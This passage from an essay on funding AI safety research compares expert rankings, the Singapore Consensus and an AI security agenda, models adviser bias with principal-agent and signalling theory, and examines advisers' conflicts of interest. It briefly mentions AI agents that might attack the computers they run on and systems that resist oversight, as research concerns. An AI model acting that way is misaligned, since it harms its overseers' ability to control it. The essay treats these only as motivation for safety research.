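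Averages also hide disagreement. Respondents disagreed most about building AI systems so that people can prove things about their behaviour, the approach behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Twelve people rated it and it ranked 45th, so a funder that followed the ranking would have passed it over.

The survey also doesn't show how interpretability as a whole compares with evaluation. Checking whether interpretability methods work ranked 13th, but tracing individual features and circuits inside a model, which is what many people mean by interpretability, ranked 60th. If O'Brien and colleagues had treated interpretability as a single area, it would have ranked somewhere in between, and the results would have hidden this difference.

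### Areas that got no score

O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 of the 105 areas from the ranking because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These included every area under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. Those areas are missing only because few specialists in them replied, though a quick reader could mistake their absence for a low score.

One of the missing areas was research on preventing AI from concentrating power in a few hands. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Extreme centralisation of power was among the five that the experts expected to be most severe, along with dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people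 give their ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's and then revise their own.

Saeri and colleagues ranked risks rather than research. One of these, "competitive dynamics", is that companies or states racing one another will release unsafe systems, and a £450,000 university grant seems unlikely to do much about that. They also asked experts how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. Without practical countermeasures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance. With countermeasures, the number fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Where existing measures would remove much of the danger, a government may do better to apply them than to pay for more research. The case for research is stronger for the five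 risks that stayed high, if researchers have a plausible way to reduce them.

Another dropped area was testing whether AI systems can do AI research. AI developers have since begun to automate large parts of their own safety work, so a survey that closed in March 2025 is a poor guide to how urgent that topic is now.

### Whether specialists favour their own field

Respondents chose categories they had expertise in, so people who build evaluations mostly scored evaluations, and security engineers scored security. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that any bias towards one's own subject would therefore be roughly equal across areas and so would not affect the ranking.

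For the ranking to be fair, specialists in different areas must inflate their scores by nearly the same amount, because multiplying the two scores magnifies small differences. Suppose two areas both deserve a 4 on each question. If the specialists in one are frank, their area gets 16 points and comes 19th. If the specialists in the other add half a point to each answer out of enthusiasm, their area gets 20.25 points and comes second.

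The survey offers some evidence that not all specialists inflated the ratings of their own fields. The three people who rated research into why very large networks learn as well as they do gave it an average importance of 2. Theorists may have been more modest than other specialists, or may have taken the question about severe harm more literally. Because the answers were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check who had overrated their own work.

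They regard it as a strong signal for funders that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. I would expect a similar result from any group of researchers asked about their own subjects. The comparison between areas is more informative. A future survey could improve it by asking everyone to score the same five or six areas as well as their own, to show which groups tend to score generously.

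### Agreeing on a list in Singapore

In April 2025 the Singapore government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers, AI developers and officials, to agree on priorities for technical safety research. The result was *The Singapore Consensus* (2025).

Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song, Lan Xue, Luke Ong, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell, Tegan Maharaj and Ya-Qin Zhang formed the planning committee that wrote the first draft. They drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and on lists of priorities from AI companies, academics and government bodies. They sent the draft to everyone at the conference and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments, aiming to record points of broad agreement.

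The committee sorted the research into three parts. Risk assessment means measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. Development means building systems that are trustworthy from the start, by specifying what they should do, designing them to do it and verifying that they do. Control means watching a system after release and stepping in when something goes wrong. A researcher worried about biological weapons could work in any of the three, by measuring how much a model helps a novice, by removing dangerous material from its training data, or by monitoring what people ask it.

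The committee also marked some topics as "areas of mutual interest", where rival companies or countries would gain from sharing results. It compared these rivals to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information. This category could help a government choose what to fund jointly with others, but it is less help in deciding what to fund first. In a publication a month after the conference, O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that none of the existing overviews, including the Singapore one, tried to rank research directions.

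People agree more easily on a list of topics than on a ranking. Adding a topic to a list takes no money from the others, so a delegate who thinks the topic is a waste of money has little reason to oppose it. The same delegate might object strongly if the topic were going to take a tenth of a fixed budget. Wide agreement on the list therefore doesn't show that the participants would have agreed on how to spend money.

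The organisers held a second meeting in May 2026 and published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) in July. All eight members of the original committee stayed on and six more joined, including the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The biggest change was that societal resilience, previously a topic within control, became a fourth part. The contributors explained that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also called three needs critical after the past year's events: dealing with misuse, making models safe when anyone can download them, and finding tests and controls that still work on systems that resist oversight.

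The new edition has a chapter for officials, meant to inform research funding, that regroups the research by policy area, such as cyber misuse, child safety, mental health and the use of AI agents in business. For cyber misuse, for instance, it recommends harder tests of offensive ability, tools that help defenders patch software faster, monitoring of groups of AI agents, tests of what open models can do after someone retrains them for harm, and shared reporting of serious incidents. The chapter doesn't rank these recommendations or indicate whether cyber misuse should get more funding than mental health.

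For a budget-holder, the most useful part of that chapter is the contributors' assessment that the science on sexual images of children and fake nudes is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't remove. Elsewhere they write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A ministry that acted on this assessment might spend less on research into these images and more on enforcement, advice that a list of research topics rarely gives.

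### Scoring security projects by effort

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) is an agenda of 18 priorities. Most of the lead authors come from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and RAND, a research organisation. The agenda uses "AI security" to mean the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, including protecting models from theft, using AI to defend software, and containing AI agents that might attack the computers they run on.

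They began with interviews. Five of the 30 people they invited agreed, and from these conversations they drew up about 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society then met at a workshop, where they proposed more projects and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. Finally, two researchers searched public sources for existing efforts aimed at the same goal. The team scored 68 projects with this formula:

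cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term accounts for neglectedness. If nobody is working on a project, the sum in brackets is 1 and the project keeps its full score. If nine teams already are, the sum is 10 and the score falls to a tenth of that.

Before averaging, the team converted the importance ratings from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the raters' scoring guide. A 5 then counts ten times as much as a 4, whereas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues it counts only a quarter more. The conversion can change the ranking. For example, a project with seven 4s and three 5s has a higher plain average than one with five 3s and five 5s (4.3 to 4.0), but a lower converted average (37 to 50.5). The converted scale suits a funder looking for a few outstanding projects, but it gives each person who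 awards a 5 a lot of influence. The top project for importance, a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, averaged 46.89. Participants could leave blanks, and that average is possible only if nine people scored the project and four of them gave it a 5.

The most cost-effective project was a free online hub of guidance on AI security. Its importance score of 8.75 was less than a fifth of the deterrence strategy's, but it scored 2.29 for cost-effectiveness, compared with 0.18 for the deterrence strategy. Among the 20 projects whose scores the team published in full, the highest importance score is about five times the lowest, while the highest cost-effectiveness score is roughly a hundred times the lowest. The cost-effectiveness ranking therefore depends mainly on the effort estimates, which came from only seven people.

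To choose the 18 priorities, the team took the top ten projects on each measure. One project, a set of protocols for auditing AI companies, was on both lists, which left 19. (The paper's text gives the number of shared projects as two, but its tables show one.) The team then merged three similar projects on sharing information about threats and incidents, which left 17, and added government background checks for staff at AI companies, which had ranked eleventh for cost-effectiveness.

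Several of these priorities, such as issuing a deterrence strategy or vetting a company's staff, are not research, and a research council can't carry them out. The four projects closest to laboratory work were secure hardware for storing models, protected computing, proofs that an AI system cannot take certain actions, and AI that writes safer code. All four were in the top ten for importance, but none scored above 0.12 for cost-effectiveness. A research funder that sorted the whole list by cost-effectiveness would end up writing guidance documents, so it would learn more by comparing these four projects with one another.

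Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of the recommendations could increase demand for what Irregular sells. These include the auditing protocols and the specifications for red-teaming (testing by simulated attack), which ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. RAND gave its independent reviewers the disclosure beforehand and asked them to look for bias in the method. Their review could detect bias in the method, but not a workshop participant who sincerely overrates their own line of work.

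The security agenda and the 2025 survey agree in places. Experts in both rated protected computing as highly important and hard to achieve, and wanted better ways to supervise AI agents. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, given how few people answered each time.

### Why a ranking is not a budget

Suppose a government accepts one of these rankings completely. It still doesn't know where to put its next million pounds, because that depends on how much each agenda already has. Money usually buys less as an agenda grows, since the best teams and the easiest questions go first. A simple way to represent this is

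value = weight × √spending,

where the weight stands for the agenda's importance. Under this formula an agenda needs four times the money to produce twice the value.

Take an agenda with a weight of 10 that already receives £40 million, and another with a weight of 4 that receives £5 million. One more million adds

10 × (√41 − √40) = 0.79

to the first and

4 × (√6 − √5) = 0.85

to the second. The lower-ranked agenda should get the money.

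The second agenda should get the extra money only until its budget reaches £6.4 million. At that point the two budgets are in the ratio of their squared weights, 6.25 to 1, and under this formula an extra pound is equally valuable in either agenda. After that, about 86p of every extra pound should go to the first. The first agenda does deserve far more money in total, as the ranking implied, but it already had that money.

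The answer also depends on how quickly returns diminish. With the square root, doubling an agenda's budget raises its value by 41%. If doubling the budget raised the value by 50%, the next million would add 1.26 to the first agenda and 1.15 to the second, favoring the higher-ranked agenda. Nobody can measure the difference between 41% and 50% for a field as young as AI safety. When two options are this close, a funder might as well split the money. The calculation is more useful when one agenda has 50 times as much money as another of similar weight.

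Gekker and colleagues divide by what already exists, which penalises crowding more harshly. If a funder divided each agenda's weight by its spending, the first would score 0.25 and the second 0.80, and the second would score higher until its spending reached £16 million. Counting efforts is cruder than counting money, since a company division with 200 staff and a university group of three each count as one. Gekker and colleagues note that they couldn't see confidential work in companies and governments, so some areas are probably less neglected than their scores suggest.

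The square root fails altogether for an agenda that needs a large sum before it produces anything. It treats the first million as the most valuable, but the first million towards a secure chip may buy little more than a design study. O'Brien and colleagues interpret their important-but-hard areas this way. A small funder should probably avoid these areas or pool its money with other funders, because a grant too small to matter wastes money.

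To turn a ranking into a budget, an official needs a rough weight for each agenda, the amount that everyone already spends on it, and some idea of what more money would achieve. The surveys supply the weights. To estimate current spending, a government could at least add up its own grants by agenda and ask the main philanthropies and companies for their totals. To estimate what more money would achieve, it could ask experts what an area would achieve with £2 million, £10 million and £50 million. Their answers would be guesses, but they could suggest where returns start to fall, which the single amount that O'Brien and colleagues asked about can't show.

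### Moving researchers to a new subject

A budget also assumes that researchers will move to the topics it funds. Kyle Myers tested this in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) by studying how biomedical scientists responded when NIH offered grants for work on particular topics. He found that it takes a substantial amount of money to persuade a scientist to change direction even slightly. Scientists' skills, equipment, students and reputations are tied to their current subject, and switching puts some of that at risk.

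For a small agenda, part of the first few million may therefore go to persuading people to enter the field, which makes neglected subjects cost more to fund than the square-root formula suggests. Myers also found that the targeted grants tended to attract more productive scientists, a benefit that may outweigh the extra cost.

A funder can reduce the cost by asking researchers to make a smaller change of subject. AISI did this in the Alignment Project by grouping its open questions by academic discipline. Bergemann and Morris, for example, could apply the economics of incentives to AI systems without becoming machine learning researchers. A funder can instead pay people who haven't settled on a subject yet. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, proposed a US fellowship for doctoral students and recent PhD graduates to work on priority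 topics in AI security. A second group of fellows would run small, fast grants. Kraprayoon estimated the cost at about $40 million a year, including the grants. This is slower because a student who starts now will take years to produce much, and the ranking may have changed by then.

### Whether governments have followed the rankings

On its web page for the 2025 *Expert Survey*, IAPS advises Congress and agencies such as NSF to consider funding the most promising areas directly. Kraprayoon, one of the survey's co-authors, went further in his memo. He wanted the White House science office and NSF to write the priorities into national plans and publish a yearly survey of which challenges mattered most. He also suggested that agencies could begin by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research money to security and assurance. That is one of the few figures anyone has attached to these priorities,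 but it covers the whole field and doesn't divide the money among agendas.

He also proposed a consortium of government, companies and universities led jointly by DARPA and NSF. The two agencies now run AI Forge together, and its themes of reliability, understandable systems and security overlap with his. His proposal may have influenced the program, but DARPA and NSF had their own reasons to work on those subjects, and there is no evidence that they took the idea from him or the ranking from the survey.

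Singapore, whose officials helped to write the Consensus, announced S$1 billion in January 2026 for public AI research from 2025 to 2030. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*, new research centres will focus on four areas, one of which is responsible AI, including protection against misuse. The other three, which the Consensus was never meant to cover, are AI that needs less computing power and data, new methods of building AI, and general-purpose AI. The Consensus is at most one influence on this funding, which continues a programme that had already spent more than S$500 million between 2019 and 2023.

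Funders can also influence the experts. AISI opened its call for research on societal resilience in October 2024, well before the Singapore Consensus gave the subject its own part. The planning committee also used AISI's research priorities, among other documents, to write its first draft in 2025. A British minister therefore could not cite the Consensus as fully independent support for AISI's programme.

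## Whether advisers serve the funder's aims

A panel that judges research well may still give a funder bad advice, because its members may want different things from the funder. Economists analyse such situations with principal-agent theory, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who has better information about the task and interests of their own.

In the 1990s several scholars applied principal-agent theory to research funding. In 1993 Dietmar Braun wrote about funding agencies, which sit between the government and scientists and depend on both. In 1996 David Guston asked how politicians who can't judge science can make sure that scientists work honestly and productively. In 1998 Barend van der Meulen treated relations between government and science as a game in which early habits become hard to change.

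### The chain from voters to researchers

Public funding involves several steps of delegation. Voters choose a government, whose ministry gives an agency a budget. The agency asks a committee for advice, and researchers do the work. At each step, the party that delegates (the principal) faces the same problems. The party it delegates to (the agent) may withhold useful information (hidden information) or work carelessly when nobody can see (hidden effort). The principal may also have chosen the wrong agent.

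| Link | Hidden information | Hidden effort | The wrong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters to ministry | Ministers hear warnings about AI that voters don't | Voters see the sum announced, but not how much thought went into dividing it | A party wins on other issues and appoints a minister with no interest in AI safety |
| Ministry to agency | Agency staff know which agendas are stalling | The ministry can check that money was spent on time more easily than that it was spent well | The agency's leaders are gifted researchers but poor grant-makers |
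| Agency to committee | Reviewers know which applicants are their friends or rivals | The agency receives a score and can't tell whether the reviewer skimmed the proposal | The best-known experts have the closest ties to AI companies |
| Committee to researchers | Applicants know the weak points of their own plans | A team spends the grant on work it would have done anyway | A good writer of proposals turns out to be a poor researcher |

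Funders have fairly good tools for choosing and overseeing research teams. Alignment Project teams had to show a track record, which makes a bad choice less likely but also shuts out some newcomers. Teams are paid after they report on milestones, and they must submit a final report. UK AISI told applicants that funders might stop the money or reclaim part of it if a project failed. It did not require laboratory visits.

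A funding agency can monitor its grantees more easily than its advisory committee. A grantee eventually produces a paper or some code, but an adviser who recommends more money for interpretability produces only a recommendation, which is hard to judge because nobody sees what the money would have achieved elsewhere.

The real chain is also more complicated than the table shows. The Alignment Project has sixteen backers, including AISI, so its reviewers work for several principals at once. A ministry wants safer AI for the public, while an investor in the same coalition may also want a return. Many committee specialists also apply for grants themselves.

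### How much a biased adviser can say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what happens when a well-informed person sends a message to someone whose decision affects them both.

Suppose an official must set the budget for one research agenda. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £10 million, represented here on a scale from 0 to 1. The adviser knows the right amount and the official doesn't. The official's loss is the square of the gap between the budget and the right amount, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The adviser's loss is the square of the gap between the budget and an amount 0.1 (£1 million) above the right one. The official knows about this bias but can't check the advice.

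An adviser who wants to spend 0.1 more than the official does can't credibly report an exact figure. If the official took the figure at face value, an adviser who knew that the right amount was 0.5 would say 0.6. An official who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the adviser would say 0.7, and the official would learn to subtract 0.2. At every step, one of them would have a reason to adjust again.

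A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the adviser says only "low" when the right amount is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The official then picks the middle of the range indicated, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An adviser who knows that the right amount is exactly 0.3 would like a budget of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so has no preference between them. Below 0.3 the adviser prefers the smaller budget, and above 0.3 the larger one, so the adviser has no reason to lie and the official can believe the message.

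If the adviser's bias is b, the line between the two categories falls at 0.5 − 2b. When b is 0.1, there is no room for a third category, such as "medium". The adviser stays honest only if each range is wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4, so three ranges would take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 on a scale that is only 1 long.

An official who knows only that the right amount lies in a range of width w has an expected loss of w²/12. With no advice, w is 1 and the loss is 0.083. With the advice it is

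0.3 × (0.3²/12) + 0.7 × (0.7²/12) = 0.031.

If the official lets the adviser set the budget, the budget will always be 0.1 too high, and the loss is 0.1², or 0.010. The typical error (the square root of the loss) is about £2.9 million with no advice, £1.8 million with advice and £1 million if the adviser sets the budget.

| Adviser's bias | What the adviser can credibly say | Loss with advice | Loss if the adviser decides |
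|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | one of three levels | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | "low" or "high" | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | "low" or "high", with the line at 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | nothing | 0.083 | 0.090 |

With a bias of 0.1, the budget is right on average because the official allows for the adviser's exaggeration. But the exaggeration keeps the official from learning everything the adviser knows. As a result, an agenda that deserves £3.5 million gets £6.5 million, and so does one that deserves £9 million. The adviser dislikes this too.

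### When to hand over the decision

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared asking for advice with delegating the decision, and concluded that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their conflict of interest is small compared with the principal's uncertainty. Delegating beats asking for advice in the first three rows of the table.

With a bias of 0.3, the adviser would like to say "high" whatever the truth, so the advice carries no information. The official should still keep the decision, because a budget that is always £3 million too high is worse on average than one set at the midpoint. Handing the decision to the adviser becomes the worse choice once the bias exceeds about 0.29.

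One compromise between the two is a ceiling. If the official lets the adviser with a bias of 0.3 choose any budget up to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.054, compared with 0.083 from guessing. The ceiling binds only when the right amount is above 0.4, so below that the budget still reflects the adviser's knowledge. Ministers do something like this when they cap an agenda's budget and let specialists decide how to spend it.

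Dessein also found that the principal sometimes does best by delegating the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the adviser's bias is 0.3 and the official lets a colleague with a bias of 0.15 decide. The adviser and the colleague are only 0.15 apart, so "low" and "high" become credible again, and the official's loss is about 0.066. For this reason, a programme director who shares some of a field's enthusiasm may be useful to a sceptical ministry.

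A third compromise is for the principal to let the agent decide but keep a veto. Dessein found that keeping the veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because an agent who fears a veto shapes proposals to avoid it, so they reveal less of what the agent knows.

These results concern budgets, where any amount is possible, but in a grant round each proposal usually gets a yes or a no. *Accept or Reject* analyses that kind of decision and finds that, when the principal has no information of its own, biased advice leads to the same outcome as letting the adviser decide. The adviser recommends some weak projects along with enough good ones that the principal is still better off accepting them all. A funder without independent knowledge therefore gets little protection from keeping its panel "only advisory" when it picks projects.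 The difference between advising and deciding matters more when the funder divides money between agendas.

### What the example leaves out

In the example the adviser already knows the right answer. Real advisers have to find it out, and the funder can't see how much effort they put in. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) starts from the point that an adviser who plans to withhold information has little reason to gather it. If a less detailed study is always possible and always takes less effort, the adviser learns only as much as they intend to pass on. An adviser who can credibly say only "low" or "high" won't spend a week working out whether the figure is 0.5 or 0.8. So even if advisers report everything they know, the funder could still miss most of what they could have learned.

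*Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an article in the American Economic Review, models an expert who chooses what to study. An expert with the power to decide learns which action suits them best and takes it. An expert who can only advise knows that the decision-maker will discount such self-serving research, and so may study something useful to both. Dessein's comparison leaves out this reason to ask for advice rather than delegate the decision. A committee that has to persuade an official may look into questions it would ignore if it controlled the money.

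Other features of real committees make advice more useful than the example suggests. Some claims can be checked, such as whether another team has already run the proposed experiment. Advisers who serve for years may also give up a small gain now to keep the official's trust. But an official rarely knows the size of an adviser's bias, or even its direction.

The example also has only one agenda. Suppose an adviser wants £1 million too much for each of two agendas, interpretability and capability evaluation. If the official fixes the total and asks the adviser to divide it between them, the biases cancel and the adviser has no reason to give a misleading answer. Funders would therefore be sensible to ask committees how to divide a fixed sum, rather than how much each agenda needs. This fails if the adviser favours one agenda over the other, as most specialists do.

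### Experts judging their own field

The economist Danielle Li found in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

Her theory is a yes-or-no version of Crawford and Sobel's. Suppose proposal quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a committee wants to fund only proposals above 7. A reviewer from the same field can see a proposal's quality but gains the equivalent of one extra point whenever the committee funds it. The reviewer will recommend everything above 6. The committee can't tell a 6.5 from a 9, but the recommended proposals average 8, so it funds them all. A quarter of its grants then go to proposals it would have rejected if it had known their quality. If the reviewer's gain is more than three points, the recommended proposals average less than 7, and the committee ignores the reviewer.

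*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an earlier version of the study, linked almost 100,000 NIH applications to the committees that judged them. To learn how good the rejected applications were, Li searched for papers on the same subject that the applicants published soon afterwards. She could do this because researchers often apply to NIH with nearly finished work. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

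Good applicants are cited more, so a simple comparison would not have separated favouritism from merit. Each committee had 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who served four-year terms, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. The two groups had similar qualifications, but the permanent members had more influence. Li therefore compared applicants considered at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent members.

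Li found that each additional permanent member of an NIH review committee who worked in an applicant's area raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, for example from 20% to about 20.6%. Raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation would have had the same effect. But these members also judged quality better. The link between an application's quality and its success was over 50% stronger when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area. Li estimated that if the committees had treated these applicants like any others, the quality of the research NIH funded, measured by publications and citations, would have fallen by 2–3%.

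The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded* (2017) puts the loss in the published version at about 3%. Li says there that expertise "weakly" outweighs bias, which is the right emphasis for such a small difference. Her measure may slightly overrate insiders. Researchers who already cite an applicant tend to belong to the group that will cite the applicant later, so some of the apparent foresight may be shared taste.

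By contrast, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* describes a blinded experiment in which reviewers closer to an applicant's subject gave harsher scores. Li's reviewers could see applicants' names, so both findings could hold if reviewers notice more faults in work they know well but go easier on people they know. The results may also differ because Li studied medicine and the experiment covered another field.

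The 3% average also leaves out two later harms, because Li could only count people who applied. She told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect a funder to be biased against their field may put less effort into their work and their applications. She told the American Economic Association that a clubby field can put off students who have no connections to it.

NIH's process also limited the damage any one person could do. Up to three reviewers first assessed each application, then dozens of members voted anonymously. In the period Li studied, the institutes funded applications in order of score in all but fewer than 4% of cases, so the committees in effect decided which applications were funded. A small panel in a small field would give each member's preferences more weight.

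Li's evidence covers intellectual closeness but not a reviewer's job, company or shareholding. The difference matters in AI safety because working on the same problem as an applicant gives a reviewer both knowledge and a bias, whereas working for the applicant's organisation or one of the funders adds much more bias than knowledge of the proposal's merits.

### Ties in AI safety funding

Yoshua Bengio is one of the seven expert advisers to the Alignment Project. One of the project's 60 grants went to LawZero, the non-profit he founded. LawZero (2025) described him as its co-president and scientific director in August of that year, while applications were open.

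Nothing UK AISI has published suggests that Bengio or any other adviser took part in choosing the grants. It told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, but its answer doesn't explain what reviewers had to declare or when they had to stand aside. The award itself isn't evidence of favouritism either, because about three in five shortlisted proposals won, and an organisation led by one of the most cited researchers in AI could be expected to reach the shortlist on merit.

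Excluding an adviser from the decision would not fully solve the problem. The staff who read LawZero's first application worked for an institute that was publicly relying on the name of LawZero's founder, and they might have been reluctant to reject it even if nobody asked them to favour it. Reviewers could also have marked the proposal more harshly to avoid any appearance of favour. Outsiders can't tell whether either happened without seeing the reviewers' scores.

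Another adviser, Zico Kolter, has a tie to a funder. He sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent and leads its four-person safety committee, according to the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien (2025) in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*. The committee can ask OpenAI to delay a model's release until the company has dealt with a risk. Kolter may attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board as an observer, but he is not a member. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and owns a significant share of it.

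Kolter's tie to OpenAI came before the company's funding. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* already described him as an OpenAI board member in July 2025, and OpenAI joined the coalition the following February. It is also hard to say how the tie would affect his advice. He chairs the committee meant to restrain the company when necessary, so he has more reason than most directors to want independent research into what can go wrong. But as a director he is also expected to care about OpenAI's success, and some alignment research could embarrass the company.

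UK AISI had given each funder the right to score applications by its own criteria, but OpenAI said that its grant did not influence the selection process. OpenAI joined late and described the projects it was funding as already vetted, so it may never have used that right. Anthropic and AWS had more opportunity to use it because they had been in the coalition from the start. AISI has not said which funders used it.

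A company could influence the field without affecting any scores. In the same statement, OpenAI set out a division of labour in which the leading companies do the alignment research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent teams explore conceptual and more speculative ideas. This reasonably describes who can do what, but if public funders adopted it as a plan, few independent teams would have the means to check the companies' own results. Kolter and the other advisers are there to guide the project's "direction and research focus", which would include that choice.

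The third case concerns AI research in general. Raia Hadsell, a Google DeepMind vice-president, chairs the review panel for the Fundamental AI Research Lab and leads the company's frontier AI work, according to the UK government's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*. In UKRI's call for proposals, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, the funders asked for work in areas that commercial laboratories were not pursuing. They also hoped to attract investment from those laboratories.

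Someone who runs research at an AI company knows better than almost any academic what the companies are neglecting. But their employer could gain from research that it can later use, and lose from research that produces a serious competitor. The panel made a recommendation, and EPSRC made the decision, mainly on quality but also on "strategic context". Companies could not apply on their own, so the panel did not have to judge a solo bid from Google DeepMind.

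In June 2026 UKRI announced two winners, led by University College London and the University of Oxford, instead of the planned one, and raised the total from £40 million to as much as £60 million. The London laboratory will develop open-source AI, partly to make Britain less dependent on a few companies that supply models. A panel working for Google would be unlikely to make that choice. However, this is only one decision, and the losing bids are not public.

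### Remedies and what they cost

The usual remedy is recusal, in which an adviser with a tie to an application takes no part in judging it. Recusal works best for ties to an applicant's organisation, which are easy to identify and affect few proposals. An adviser with a stake in one of 101 shortlisted proposals can still judge the other 100.

Recusing panel members only from bids they have an interest in works less well when there are few awards. EPSRC first planned to fund a single laboratory, so a member with an interest in one bid would also gain from giving its rivals low scores, and would have to leave the panel entirely. UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab Intent to Apply* (2026) required universities to declare by 16 March that they meant to apply, so that EPSRC could plan the panel's membership. This was a sensible precaution, but the government had named the chair on 4 March, before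 it could know the full list of applicants.

When ties are common, recusal can make a panel's scores less reliable. If individual scores have a reliability of 0.2, about the level in the Norwegian data, the average of eight members' scores has a reliability of 0.67. If half of the members step aside, it falls to 0.50, and the four who leave probably know the subject best. A rule that excluded anyone who had cited the applicant would have this effect on nearly every proposal in a field as small as interpretability.

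Paul Christiano's case illustrates a drawback of recusal. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, is a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the US government body that tests advanced models. In 2026 Christiano also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which said that Christiano would step back, in the government job, from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second condition is justified because a harsh report on a rival company could help OpenAI. But evaluating models is CAISI's main work and had been Christiano's too, so the government keeps an expert who is barred from the work for which it most needs one.

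Disclosure sacrifices much less expertise, because advisers declare their interests and still take part, and the funder takes those interests into account. But it can make decisions worse. In the earlier example, an official who doesn't know about an adviser's bias of 0.1 and follows the adviser's figure loses 0.010, while one who knows about it, and therefore stops trusting exact figures, loses 0.031. Disclosure makes the official worse off when the bias is small but protects the official when it is large, because following an adviser with a bias of 0.4 would lead to a loss of 0.160, twice the loss from guessing. It may therefore be better for funders to ask for declarations of large interests, such as jobs, board seats, shares and pending applications, and to worry less about past co-authorship.

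The Alignment Project could easily improve on this by adding a line about these ties under each adviser's name. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a page of advisers that describes Kolter as a professor and head of department at Carnegie Mellon but omits his OpenAI board seat. It describes Bengio as a professor in Montreal and scientific director of Mila, a research institute there, but omits LawZero. AISI's announcement of the grants names Bengio as LawZero's founder but doesn't mention that he advises the project. Both advisers may have declared these ties to AISI privately, and the ties are easy to find, but readers have to combine two or three pages to see them.

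Rotation limits how long one person's preferences can shape a field. Permanent members of NIH review committees served four-year terms. Li found that they had more influence than equally qualified temporary members, which suggests that much of the influence comes with the seat and will pass to the next member. Rotation spreads bias among more people without reducing it at any given meeting. It helps only if successors come from outside their predecessors' circles. If every interpretability expert on a committee hands over to a former student, the committee's opinions will hardly change.

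Replacing members regularly also wastes experience, since new members need time to learn what a funder wants and which past projects failed. A small field can still supply enough people for an advisory board, because a board of seven with two-year terms would need 35 people in a decade. Finding 35 qualified people with no ties to the main companies would be much harder.

The remaining option is to bring in reviewers from outside the field, or at least from outside the circle of companies and institutes that fund it. AISI did this on a large scale for the systemic grants. Li's estimate applies best to this option, because her calculation removed both the knowledge and the favouritism of related reviewers, and the result was 2–3% worse. That is a small loss if a funder has reason to think that its insiders are more biased than NIH's. But a cell biologist judging a neuroscience proposal shares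 training and methods with the applicant, while an economist judging an interpretability proposal may share neither, so the loss in AI safety could be several times larger.

A funder can avoid part of that loss by taking evidence from insiders and leaving the decision to outsiders. Insiders answer written questions with checkable answers, such as whether the method has been tried before, whether the team has access to the model it needs, and what result would show that the idea had failed, but they do not score the proposal. People from neighbouring fields, such as statisticians or security engineers, then read the answers and decide. This takes more time than a single panel, and the outsiders will sometimes miss what a specialist would have seen. It makes most sense for the few large grants where a company or an adviser has something substantial to gain.

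## Coordination within committees and between funders

Capable advisers who share the funder's aims can still make bad decisions as a group. They may skim the proposals, keep useful facts to themselves, or score each project sensibly while no one checks whether the selected projects make a good portfolio. Separate funders may each have a reasonable plan but together fund one agenda three times and another not at all.

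### Why committee members read too little

Most advisers have full-time jobs elsewhere, and reading a proposal carefully can take an evening. The whole committee gains from the better decision, whoever did the reading. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) showed that committee members therefore gather less information than would be best for all of them.

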